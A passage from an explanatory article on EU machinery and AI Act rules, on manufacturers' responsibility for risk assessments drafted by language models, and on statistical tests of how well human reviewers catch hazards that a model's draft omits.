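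| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery has its own row because the Omnibus moved it out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead write those requirements, including Article 14, into the Machinery Regulation. Article 14 will apply directly to lifts and pressure equipment, unless the Commission limits it because product law already provides equal protection.

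The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months without these AI requirements. Its general safety requirements will still apply in full, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out, so a manufacturer can't leave an AI-controlled guard out of the risk assessment.

### Who answers for the risk assessment?

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must ensure that someone carries out a risk assessment, design the machine accordingly and keep the technical documentation. By issuing the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance.

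The manufacturer may hire a consultant or use a language model, but neither takes over this responsibility. If ChatGPT omits the danger of cleaning the sheeter with its guard off, the manufacturer is still responsible for the omission. It might have a separate contractual claim against a consultant. The current Machinery Directive, which applies until 20 January 2027, also makes the manufacturer responsible, so the new regulation doesn't change who is responsible for an AI-written analysis.

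A user who substantially modifies a machine can legally become its manufacturer. For example, if a bakery fits a much faster motor to its dough sheeter and the greater danger calls for a new guard with its own safety controls, the bakery may have to assess the modified machine. Bakeries rarely employ safety engineers, so they will be tempted to use a chatbot, and the person who checks its answer may be worse at risk analysis than the model.

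For most machines, including a dough sheeter, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the risk assessment before sale. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documents later. But the engineer who reviews the model's draft will often be the last person to look for a missing hazard before someone uses the machine.

Legal responsibility gives the manufacturer a strong reason to check the draft carefully, but it doesn't show whether the check works. While a court can establish after an accident that the manufacturer should have found the hazard, the manufacturer needs to know beforehand how many hazards its reviewers miss.

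### Qualifying the whole workflow

Siddique's competence shadow model predicts that engineers find fewer hazards after reading an AI draft. Siddique argues that assessors should qualify the workflow as well as the tool, an idea that follows naturally from ISO 26262. If a company avoids qualifying a language model by relying on its reviewers, it should have to show that they catch the model's errors.

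The assessor would examine the model version, prompt and document store together with the reviewers' experience, the time they get, and whether they write their own hazard list before they see the model's. Two companies with the same model could therefore get different results. A company that halved the review time would have changed the workflow, even if the software stayed the same.

The most direct evidence would come from planting omissions in finished analyses. If reviewers catch all *n* planted omissions, the number needed to show a catch rate above *c* with 95% confidence is

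n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln c.

By this formula, reviewers would have to catch 29 omissions in a row to show a catch rate of 90%. At two omissions per analysis and one day per review, the test would take about 15 working days. Showing a rate of 99% would require 299 catches in a row. The 29-omission test is also strict, because a team with a true catch rate of 95% would pass it only about 23% of the time. The formula treats omissions as independent trials, but one reviewer may miss several for the same reason, so the company should use several reviewers and different machines.

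The company would also need a comparison group working without the draft to show that the model helps at all. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a fall from 85% of hazards found to 68%, the size of the fall in Siddique's illustrative example, would take roughly 95 hazards per group. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% would take about 900 per group, more than most companies could manage.

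Critics can reasonably object that the test adds cost even though no standard sets a sufficient catch rate and experts may disagree about which hazards belong on the reference list. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the company may have to repeat the test before it has recovered the cost. A small manufacturer might respond by using the chatbot unofficially and leaving it out of the documents.

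Cost is a stronger objection to testing reviewers than the lack of an agreed threshold. ISO 26262 already lets companies claim "high" detection without a threshold, and a company can compare its reviewers with its own engineers working without AI, which doesn't require the whole industry to agree on a number. Assessors could limit the cost by requiring a test only when a company uses human review to justify TD1 for hazard identification, and by letting companies that make similar machines share the altered analyses used in the test. A company that lets a model write the first hazard list and claims TD1 would have to show how many missing hazards its reviewers found, while one that uses a model only to format tables wouldn't need the test.
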